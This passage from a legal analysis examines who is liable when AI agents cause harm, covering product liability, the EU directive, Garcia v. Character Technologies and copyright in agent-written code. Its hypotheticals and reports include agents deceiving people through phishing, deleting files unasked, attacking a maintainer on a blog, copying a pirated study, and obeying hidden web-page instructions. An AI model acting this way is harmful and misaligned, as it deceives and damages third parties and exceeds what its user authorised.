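The state wants OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance, change its practices, give up profits and pay up to $2,500 per violation. These remedies might prevent another attack, but they don't include damages for Hugging Face. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly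 with public information and redacted documents. Both suits are still at an early stage, and neither has a reported ruling on liability.

### The CLAIM Act

In October, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that the bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The company in the worked example could still decide against the $300,000 monitoring, but it would have to pay the $10 million if the harm occurred.

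A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents under both civil and criminal law, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). But developers would be liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. If courts read "reasonable" in the usual way, the company in the example would still owe nothing.

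Neither proposal is law. A strict-liability statute would close the gap in Weil's phishing case only if it covered purely financial loss as well as injury and damaged property. It would also need to define who counts as the developer when one company trains a model, a second modifies it and a third sells the agent.

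## Is an AI agent a product, and what makes it defective?

Manufacturers already face strict liability for defective products. If a loose wire sets a toaster on fire, its maker has to pay for the burned kitchen even if everyone at the factory was careful. That rule could help a woman whose AI agent deletes her family photos, since she may be unable to show that anyone at the developer was careless. But she would have to persuade the court that the agent is a product and then show what was wrong with it.

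### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability defines three kinds of defect. A toaster has a manufacturing defect if it left the factory with a loose wire that wasn't in the plans. It has a design defect if the plans themselves were dangerous, for example by putting the heating element next to a plastic panel. It has a warning defect if the maker didn't warn users about a danger they needed to know about.

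Liability is strictest for manufacturing defects. Design claims are closer to negligence because section 2(b) requires the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. For the toaster, an engineer might testify that a metal panel would have cost 40 cents more.

Some states are more generous to injured people. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court refused to require proof of an alternative design, and asked whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. California often lets the injured person use that test too. If she argues instead that the design is too risky, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

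Judges developed product liability rules for cars, ladders and kitchen appliances. The rules rest on four assumptions that are all open to doubt for an AI agent: the product is a physical object, it works much the same on the day of the accident as on the day of the sale, its maker controlled the design, and an expert can describe a safer design.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on AI as a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The ruling came early in the case, when the judge had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true. According to those allegations, Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play characters, in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Within months he had withdrawn from his family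 and left his basketball team, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. His parents took away his phone. In February 2024 he found it, exchanged a few last messages with that character, and killed himself.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected what its characters wrote. Precedent supported them, because courts generally don't treat ideas as products. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims against the makers of games and films that allegedly inspired a teenager to kill three classmates.

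In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed by separating the app's design from its content. Garcia's complaints about content concerned sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Her complaints about design were that the app did not check users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human habits such as stammering. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from design choices like these. She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count.

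This distinction is less firm than it looks. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but a plaintiff could say the same about almost anything a chatbot writes. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* found the company's arguments for dismissal forceful, above all its claim that the suit targeted protected expression. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so the case did not test either view further, and the order remains one trial judge's reading of unproven allegations.

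### From chatbots to agents

By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, had sued in San Francisco a year earlier, claiming defective design and failure to warn.

Florida's Attorney General also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) accuses them of breaking the state's consumer-protection law and includes a strict-liability count. Many of its complaints resemble Garcia's, including weak age checks, features that encourage compulsive use, and human mannerisms that win users' trust. The state also accuses OpenAI of inadequate safety testing. Strict liability normally compensates an injured person, so that count may be harder for a state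 to win than the consumer-protection claims, which allow it to seek penalties.

These cases are mostly about what a chatbot said to its user. An AI agent can delete a stranger's files without saying anything to anyone, which removes some of the obstacles Garcia faced. A developer would struggle to call a command to delete a folder protected speech, because the command doesn't communicate an idea. The First Amendment would matter more for an agent that published something, like the coding agent that attacked a software maintainer on its blog.

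Product liability also protects people who never bought or used the product. Florida's Supreme Court extended it to foreseeable bystanders in *West v. Caterpillar* (1976), after a road grader reversed into a woman. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court applied product liability to software. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who argued that the app's design had distracted the driver. The court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not the ideas it conveyed. *Brookes* is a better precedent for AI agents than *Garcia*, although the software's alleged role in the injury still depended on a human driver's actions.

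However, agents strengthen the argument that software is a service, which American product liability doesn't cover. An agent that finds and books a flight, for example, does a travel agent's job. But a provider can't easily make this argument if it avoids a duty of loyalty by claiming to supply only a tool, because a company that supplies tools sounds like a manufacturer.

AI agents break the assumption that a product is a physical object, but the Restatement already lets courts treat things such as electricity as products when people distribute and use them much like physical goods. Courts disagree about how far this goes. A California state court described Facebook in 2023 as more like a service, while a federal court in the same state allowed product claims over particular features of social media platforms.

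### Describing a safer agent

An alternative design is easy to find in the case of the deleted photos. An expert could say that the agent should have moved the files to a recycle bin for 30 days, or asked before deleting more than a hundred. Either change would have been cheap and would probably have saved the photos. Nobody would need to understand the neural network, because both safeguards belong in the ordinary software around it.

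Weil's agent that secretly turns to phishing is a harder case. Its victims could say the developer should have trained it not to deceive people, but the developer presumably tried. An engineer can't pick out a few of the model's billions of parameters and propose better values. The victims could compare the model with a rival that deceives people less often, but the rival may be worse at other tasks. The rival might also have made the same mistake on this occasion, so average error rates may fail to prove causation, as they can in negligence cases.

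A claimant who alleged a manufacturing defect would not have to identify an alternative design. But a developer typically runs the same model for every customer, so there is no single faulty copy comparable to a toaster with a loose wire. One way around this problem is Herbosch's proposal to treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. Another is to use the developer's own documents. The Restatement defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, and OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave. If an OpenAI agent violated that specification, a claimant could argue that it departed from its intended design. However, a court might decide that a flaw in every copy is a design defect, and developers could respond to such claims by publishing vaguer specifications.

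In the plainest cases, Section 3 of the Restatement allows a court to infer a defect from the accident itself, if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from a defect, such as brake failure in a new car. This would probably cover an agent that wipes a disk when its user asks it to rename one file, but probably not one that misjudges which of two similar folders is out of date.

Florida's consumer-expectations test doesn't require a plaintiff to show an alternative design, but people are still working out what to expect from an agent, and advertising will influence those expectations. The Florida Attorney General quotes a 2025 OpenAI blog post saying that users could "effortlessly plan and book travel itineraries" with its agent, and complains that some of the company's ads don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. A warning may lower a user's expectations, but it doesn't help a stranger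 whose files the agent deletes, because she never sees it.

The reasonable-alternative-design test is therefore strained but not broken when a safeguard outside the model would have prevented the harm. When only better training would have prevented it, the test's assumption that someone can describe a safer version may be false. A plaintiff can then use the consumer-expectations test in states that use it, or rely on section 3 in place of the missing proof if the malfunction is obvious.

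AI agents also strain the assumption that a product stays the same after its sale. Florida follows an older rule that the product must reach the user without substantial change. A developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and an agent that keeps notes on its user may act differently a month later. A court can deal with this by asking whether the version running on the day of the accident was defective. If the agent became dangerous over time, its ability to change in that way may itself have been a defect from the start. The practical problem is proof, because the developer may have retired the version involved in the accident long before the trial.

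In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Hawley compared them to a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The comparison supports treating AI as a product, but it makes proving a defect look easier than it is. A jury can see what went wrong with a broken toy car, whereas an agent that causes harm may be behaving exactly as its training shaped it to. Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026, when Axios described a law against non-consensual intimate images as the main federal AI statute so far.

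### The new European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and classifies the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product, so European courts may still have to separate a chatbot's design from its content.

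A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how the maker presented the product, how people would foreseeably use it, and how any ability to learn after release affects it. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design. A long list of warnings doesn't make a dangerous agent safe. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. Read literally, this would make developers liable for all such harm, but it is only a preamble, and article 10 still requires the claimant to prove a defect.

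Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The manufacturer loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control, and it has control as long as it can send updates. The developer of a cloud-based agent therefore stays responsible for as long as it runs the service. If an update or the system's own learning changes the product substantially, the result counts as a new product from that date. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that this may bring products released under the old rules within the new ones.

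Hidden instructions on a web page are a well-known danger to AI agents. Under article 13, a manufacturer can't reduce its liability on the ground that a third party's act contributed to the harm. If hidden text tricks an agent into deleting a person's photos, and the agent was defective because it was so easy to trick, the developer owes the full amount even though someone else planted the text.

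The rules on proof are the biggest change for people who can't see inside a model. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and even to compile new documents from its records. A court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as a duty to keep logs
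- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why it is hard to understand. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

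Developers still have a defence if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under their control. As with foreseeability in negligence, the outcome depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the defect. Everyone in the industry knows that agents sometimes delete things without asking, but perhaps nobody could have known that one model would do so whenever a folder had a certain name. Member states may depart from this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine that have chosen to keep it, but Finland's draft leaves it out.

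### Photos, a database and a flight

Even a claimant with perfect evidence can recover only for certain kinds of loss. The same defective agent might delete a woman's family photos, wipe a company's customer database and book a traveller on the wrong flight.

| Loss | New EU directive | US product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Family photos | Recoverable, unless she can restore them at no cost | Uncertain, because courts disagree about whether data is property |
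| A company's customer database | Not recoverable | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| The wrong flight | Not recoverable, because the loss is purely financial | Generally not recoverable, for the same reason |

The woman can claim the cost of recovering her photos. If they can't be recovered, she may get little, because family photos have hardly any market value. The directive leaves compensation for distress to national law, and German law, for example, generally allows it for injuries to body or health but not for lost belongings.

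The company can't claim at all, because the directive protects only human beings. Self-employed people can claim, but not for data that they use for work, even if they also use it privately. Physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work. If a faulty agent overheats a freelance designer's laptop and erases her client files, she can recover for the laptop if she also uses it privately, but not for the files.

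The traveller has lost only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their bank login details will bear the resulting losses. The directive doesn't change that, but it leaves intact any contract claim she may have against the agent's provider. European consumer law also lets her demand a repair or a price reduction if the software doesn't work as it should, whereas a stranger whose money the agent spent has no contract with the provider.

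The company and the stranger would have to prove fault under national law. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made that easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. So people with much larger losses of a different kind don't get the help with evidence that the owner of the photos gets.

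### Which countries are ready?

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It originally applied to products that reach the market after that date, but a correction changed this to after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products remain covered by the 1985 directive unless someone modifies them substantially.

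By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive. Twelve other states had drafts, and Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The Bundestag passed Germany's law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Northern Ireland must also implement the directive (CMS, *Transposition Time*), while the rest of the United Kingdom keeps a 1987 Act based on the previous directive.

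Delay matters because a directive binds states, not companies. In a country that misses the deadline, the woman with the deleted photos can't rely on the directive directly against a private developer. National judges must interpret their existing law in line with it as far as they can, but the 1985 rules mention neither software nor data. She could in principle sue the state for failing to act, but that would take a lot of effort relative to her loss.

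### Models that anyone can download

The premise that the maker controls the design is weakest for open-weight models, which developers publish for others to download and change. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on such a model and runs it in someone else's cloud, and the agent harms another company.

The EU's product liability directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a business builds that software into its own product, the business, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in it. Andrew, whose agent removed a stranger from a fitness class, ran the open-source assistant OpenClaw himself, so there might be no manufacturer of the assistant to sue. If he had connected it to a commercial model, the model's developer could still be liable for a defect in the model. The stranger would get nothing either way,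 because the directive doesn't cover the loss of a place in a class.

The exemption may not protect a company that gives its model away. Supplying a product for free can still be a commercial activity, such as when a company does it to attract customers to a paid service. The directive also describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use and modify, but many developers publish a model without the code and data that produced it, or under a licence that restricts its use.

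American law may be more favorable to such developers. In *Garcia*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the claim against Google proceed because Google had allegedly contributed technology to that particular app and helped integrate it. The judge said it would not have been enough for Character Technologies to use similar technology that Google had made public. A developer that publishes a model and never deals with the businesses that use it could rely on that reasoning. But the argument is weaker for an open-weight model, because those businesses use the model itself rather than similar technology.

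Under the directive, a business that substantially modifies a model and then supplies it to others becomes its manufacturer. This rule makes up well for the original developer's loss of control, since the business chose the changes and can be made to pay for them. But it doesn't cover a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards at home and uses the result himself, because he isn't engaged in a commercial activity. His victim could sue him for negligence, but he may have no money. She could also argue that the original model was defective because its safeguards were so easy to remove. The obvious safer design would be to keep the model on the developer's servers. However, a court might decide that this is a different product, just as a convertible isn't defective merely because a car with a steel roof is safer.

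## Who owns what an AI agent writes?

Most of what AI agents produce harms nobody, and some of it is worth money. Suppose a florist tells her agent, "Build me an app that plans my delivery routes", and leaves it to work. Two days later, it has finished a 20,000-line program. She sells the app to other florists, and one of them copies the code and offers the same app at half the price. She could sue the copier for copyright infringement if an employee had written the program as part of his job, but she may have no copyright because her agent wrote it.

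### What copyright protects

Copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to copy it, adapt it and sell copies. It covers computer programs as well as novels, songs and photographs. It protects how an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so a programmer may write a new app that plans delivery routes but may not copy an existing app's code without permission. A work must also be at least slightly creative, however much effort it took. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court denied copyright to the white pages of a phone book because listing people alphabetically didn't meet that requirement.

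The rule's premise is that the creative choices in a work come from a human. The Supreme Court applied it to a camera in 1884, when a company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde argued that the camera had made the picture. Sarony won because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the scene, and the camera had only recorded those choices. The florist's agent, however, made its own choices about how to divide the program into parts and how the screens would look.

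### Stephen Thaler's picture

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system he called the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture it had made, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the machine as the only author and himself as the owner. The Office refused because no human had created the picture. Thaler lost in a federal district court in 2023 and in the appeals court for the District of Columbia in March 2025.

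Judge Patricia Millett's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) relies on the wording of the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act never defines "author", but she found seven signs that Congress meant a human. Copyright belongs to the author from the start, and a machine can't own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children. An owner must sign a document to transfer the copyright. The Act refers to an author's nationality and domicile, and it defines a joint work by what its authors intended. Wherever it mentions machines, it treats them as tools.

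Millett conceded that none of these points is decisive alone. An author need not have children, and in the nineteenth century married women could be authors even though the law barred them from owning their copyrights. But together the seven points are persuasive evidence of what Congress meant.

She also relied on a commission that Congress had set up to study computers and copyright. It reported in 1978 that a computer is an "inert instrument" that does only what a person directs, in the way the person directs. That is false of the florist's agent, since nobody directed it to write any particular line. AEI's *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again* criticises judges who assume that machines merely carry out their programmers' instructions. But Millett used the report as evidence of what "author" meant to Congress, and that meaning can stay the same even though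 computers have changed.

Thaler argued that the machine was like an employee. The law treats an employer as the author of what its staff write on the job, which is how a company can be an author. Millett answered that this rule only transfers authorship from the human who did the writing to the employer, so there is no authorship to transfer if no human did the writing.

The ruling doesn't settle the florist's case. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had made and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. Millett wrote that people can have copyright in works they make with the help of AI, but she didn't decide how much they must contribute, or whether the Constitution requires a human author. If it doesn't, Congress could extend copyright to works without one.

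Thaler then petitioned the Supreme Court, which declined without comment on March 2, 2026, to hear the case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Court, had urged it to refuse, while outside groups on both sides had asked it to settle the question (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026). By refusing, the Court did not rule on who was right, and it can still take up the issue in a later case.

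### Why a prompt is usually not enough

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) addresses the question that Thaler had raised too late. It concludes that existing law can deal with AI-generated works, and that prompts alone don't give users of current systems enough control to make them authors.

The Office compares the user to someone who commissions a work. In *CCNV v. Reid*, a charity conceived a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but a court held that these were only ideas and did not make the charity an author. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a court reasoned that a customer who supplies the idea for a program is no more its author than the supplier of the disk. But a man who had a printer rescale and combine some maps did count as the author, because he specified the result in detail and the printer only carried out his instructions.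 So a person can be the author of something another person physically made, but only if she decided how it would express the idea.

The Office published an AI-generated picture of a cat alongside its prompt to show how little a prompt controls the result. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists features of the picture that the prompt did not specify, including the cat's breed, colouring and pose, and an incongruous human hand. The Office also rejected the argument that a user becomes an author by revising the prompt many times.

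Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, had told the Office that a user should be the author if her instructions are so detailed that the output reflects her own original conception. That seems right in principle, and the Office left room for it by basing its conclusion on the technology available at the time. Models that follow instructions more closely would strengthen the claims of users who give detailed ones. But agents weaken most users' claims, because people use them to avoid giving details. The florist's one sentence contains the same amount of her own expression even if a better agent builds more from it.

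Jason Allen is challenging the Office's view in a federal court in Colorado. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, and he says he entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make it. The Office refused to register the picture, and he sued in September 2024. According to Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, he asked the court on August 25, 2025 to rule for him without a trial. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that he compared using AI to using a camera, and that the Office replied in January 2026 that he was claiming expression that Midjourney had created. No ruling had been reported by early December. Even if Allen wins, the decision may not help the florist, who gave one instruction rather than hundreds.

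### Britain and China

Under section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work with no human author is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. The copyright lasts 50 years. The florist set the goal, started the agent and paid for the computing, so she has a good claim to be the author. But the agent's developer could argue that it did far more of the arranging. In *Nova v Mazooma* (2006), a case about images displayed by a pool video game, the judge held that the programmer had made the arrangements and the player had not. AI providers can avoid such disputes by assigning to the user, in their terms of service, any rights they have in the output.

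Originality is a bigger obstacle. British courts now ask whether a work is its author's own intellectual creation, a test that the Court of Appeal applied in *THJ v Sheridan* (2023). A work that by definition had no human author would seem to fail it. Section 9(3) may therefore name an owner for works that the rest of the Act doesn't protect. In December 2024 the British government began consulting on whether to abolish the section.

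The Beijing Internet Court took a different approach in November 2023. A man surnamed Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger used the picture without permission to illustrate a poem. Li had chosen many prompts, set technical parameters and adjusted both until he was satisfied. The court found that the picture reflected his own intellectual effort, recognised him as its author, and ordered the blogger to apologise and pay him 500 yuan, about $70. The US Copyright Office would probably have treated most of his choices as ideas, which copyright does not protect.

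Chinese courts don't always side with the user. A court in Zhangjiagang later refused to protect AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because the claimant hadn't shown enough creative input. Since the florist wrote only one sentence, the florist's claim would be weak even in Beijing.

### What the florist can protect

If the florist changed nothing, American law almost certainly gives her no copyright in the code. Her instruction was an idea for a program, like the customer's in *Payday*. Any parts the agent copied from programs written by people still belong to those people.

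Suppose instead that the agent produced five versions and she picked the fastest. She still wouldn't own the copyright, because she would have chosen a finished program rather than written one. She would have a stronger claim if she had taken the map from one version and the order form from another, since copyright protects a creative selection or arrangement. When an artist registered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with images from Midjourney, the Copyright Office protected her text and her arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the images. This protection is narrow because a competitor could copy the individual parts and arrange them differently. American courts also don't protect an arrangement that efficiency dictates, as it often does in software.

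If she rewrote a tenth of the program, those 2,000 lines are hers, provided writing them involved some creative choice. The other 18,000 remain free to copy, because rewriting part of a program, however large, gives her no rights in the rest. If she only fixed errors and renamed variables, she may own nothing. The competitor could also tell his own agent to replace her 2,000 lines with new ones that do the same job.

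| What the florist did | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | No copyright in the code | Perhaps 50 years, if a work without a human author can be original |
| Picked one of five versions | No copyright in the code | The same |
| Combined parts of several versions | Copyright in her arrangement, if it was creative and function did not dictate it | Her arrangement, and perhaps the rest |
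| Rewrote a tenth | Copyright in the original lines she wrote | Her lines, and perhaps the rest |

### Secrets, licences and databases

A business can protect a program without copyright by keeping it a trade secret, which doesn't require an author. Trade secret law covers information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If the florist ran the app on her own server and a competitor bribed her technician for the code, she could sue the competitor. But the law lets competitors study a product they have bought and work out how it was made, and it gives no protection once the code is public. A competitor could also give his own agent the same sentence and have a similar app in two days.

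Contract law can protect code that a developer gives to customers, even if the code has no copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a phone directory on disk and put the listings online, although the licence in the box forbade commercial use. The court assumed that the listings had no copyright but enforced the licence anyway. It noted that the licence would not bind a stranger who found the disk in the street. Some courts have since been less willing to enforce such terms, holding that federal copyright law overrides a contract that only forbids copying.

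Open-source projects let anyone use their code on conditions, such as crediting the authors or sharing improvements, and they enforce those conditions mainly through copyright. If agents wrote most of a project, its contributors may have little copyright to enforce.

The European Union also has a database right, which doesn't require a human author either. It lasts 15 years and belongs to whoever invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents. It might cover a list of road closures that the agent gathered from public sources, but it doesn't cover the program itself. The United States has no equivalent right.

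### Who wrote which part?

American authors generally have to register a work before they can sue for infringement. The U.S. Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to describe what the human contributed. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works with such disclosures, but it relies on applicants to tell the truth. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the ruling, predicts that the human-authorship requirement will have little practical effect, because the person who used the AI can be named as the author.

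An honest florist would therefore get no copyright, but if she lied, she could get a certificate that courts presume to be valid, as long as she registered within five years of publication. A court can disregard the registration if she knowingly gave false information that mattered to the Office's decision. But the competitor would first have to discover the lie, and the best evidence would be in her agent's logs.

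Even an honest user may not know which lines she wrote after weeks of editing alongside an agent. Programmers already use software that records every change and who made it, but those records help only if the agent's changes appear under a different name from the user's.

In mathematics, bylines no longer reliably show who the legal author is. The paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck defended this by saying the whole company had contributed. Most publishers refuse to list an AI tool as an author because it can't take responsibility for the work.

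Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans. *Quick clarification on authorship* describes that position as a political statement, not a logical consequence of what an author is. Some mathematicians refused to sign because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof can deserve to be called its author.

A byline doesn't decide who owns the copyright. Publishers use it to hold somebody responsible for mistakes, and mathematicians use it to give credit for discoveries. OpenAI can be a legal author, but only of text that its employees wrote. An AI system can't be a legal author under *Thaler*, and a mathematician doesn't become one by signing a paper that an AI system wrote. Little money is at stake in a mathematics paper, because copyright covers only the wording of a proof, and anyone may use the theorem. The same uncertainty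 about who wrote what could decide a lawsuit over a program that earns money.

### Is "nobody" an acceptable answer?

AI agents arguably haven't broken any assumption of copyright law. If no human wrote a work, nobody owns the copyright and everyone may use the work. Most of those who wrote to the Copyright Office about this issue were content with that answer for works made wholly by AI. Millett saw no reason to expect fewer original works if machines can't be authors, because machines don't respond to economic incentives.

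But a clear answer can still be a bad one. Under the old English deception offences, for example, someone who cheated an automated website clearly went free. A rule about who owns AI-written work should be judged by whether it serves copyright's purpose, which is to encourage people to create works that are expensive to make and cheap to copy. Incentives still matter when a machine writes the work, because the people who pay to run it respond to them, even though the machine may not.

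If the computing cost the florist $200 and she wanted the app for her own deliveries, she would have had it built even without copyright. Where agents make programs this cheap, the case for copyright is weaker. The case is stronger for a company that spends $5 million on agents to write a video game. It has to sell copies to earn the money back, so it can't keep the whole game secret, and its licence won't bind a stranger who gets a copy from someone else.

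The premise of human authorship is therefore false for work an agent produces unattended. Trade secrecy is a reasonable substitute for copyright when a program stays on its owner's server, and the public may not need a substitute for programs that are cheap to make. The premise breaks, with no substitute for copyright, when a work is expensive to make, contains almost no human expression and earns money only if its owner releases it. The Copyright Office found in January 2025 that nobody had made the case for new protection, but it had collected most of its evidence in 2023, before agents could write a whole program unattended.

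## Who infringes copyright when an AI agent does the copying?

An AI agent can easily copy work that belongs to somebody else, though it can't own a copyright itself. Suppose the florist asks her agent for a report on which flowers will sell best next spring. The most useful source is an industry study that costs $900. The agent finds a pirated copy on a file-sharing site, saves it to the server she rents, and takes some figures from it. Anyone may use the figures, because copyright doesn't protect facts, but the saved file is an unauthorised copy of the whole study. The florist never asked for the copy and doesn't know it is on her server.

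### Liability for copying

A person who copies a protected work without permission or a legal excuse commits direct infringement. Liability is strict, so a shop that prints a pirated poster infringes even if it honestly thought it had a licence. An honest mistake can only reduce the damages. Statutory damages normally start at $750 per work, but a court can cut them to $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect it was infringing.

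Many US courts also require volitional conduct, meaning that the defendant's own act must have produced the copy. Copyhype's *Pressing the reset button on volitional conduct* (2026) traces this rule to *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A critic of Scientology had posted the church's texts to an online newsgroup, and the computers of Netcom, an internet provider, copied them automatically. The court held that direct infringement needs "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when a customer merely uses a company's system to make a copy. *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) concerned the cable company Cablevision's plan to let customers record programmes on its servers. The Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed the button, not Cablevision, would make the copy.

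A company may be liable for copyright infringement even if someone else made the copy. Vicarious infringement applies if the company could have supervised the infringer and had a direct financial interest in the infringement, as when a dance hall hires a band that plays songs without a licence. Contributory infringement covers those who help someone else infringe. Until recently, courts generally asked whether the helper knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it.

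The Supreme Court changed that test on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had notified Cox, an internet provider, about subscribers who shared pirated music, and in 2019 a jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that contributory infringement requires intent, which a copyright owner can show only by proving that the defendant induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept the material contribution test, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

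| Claim | What the study's publisher must prove | The difficulty in the florist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | The defendant's own conduct produced the copy | No person chose this file |
| Contributory infringement | The defendant intended its service to be used for infringement | A general-purpose agent isn't tailored to piracy, and its provider didn't encourage any |
| Vicarious infringement | The defendant could supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement | There may be no infringer to supervise, and the provider earns the same fee either way |

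### A file that nobody chose

In *Netcom* and *Cartoon Network*, a customer picked the work, so the courts could excuse the company and the owner could still sue the customer. No person picked the flower study, because the florist didn't know it existed and the agent's provider didn't know about her request. If volition means choosing what to copy, neither of them infringed directly. The agent didn't either, because it isn't a person. The secondary claims then fail too, because they require a direct infringement by someone else. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives a larger hypothetical example, in which an agent asked for a report on market trends sends out other agents to harvest vast amounts of copyrighted material.

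Perplexity has tried a defence of this kind for its AI search engine. In February 2026 it asked a federal court in New York to dismiss claims by the *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, arguing that any infringing answers resulted from users' queries and not from "any volitional conduct by Perplexity" (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits*, 2026). No court had yet considered that theory for a generative AI search engine, according to Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*. In April Perplexity also argued that *Cox* ruled out the contributory claims (MLex, *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims*, 2026).

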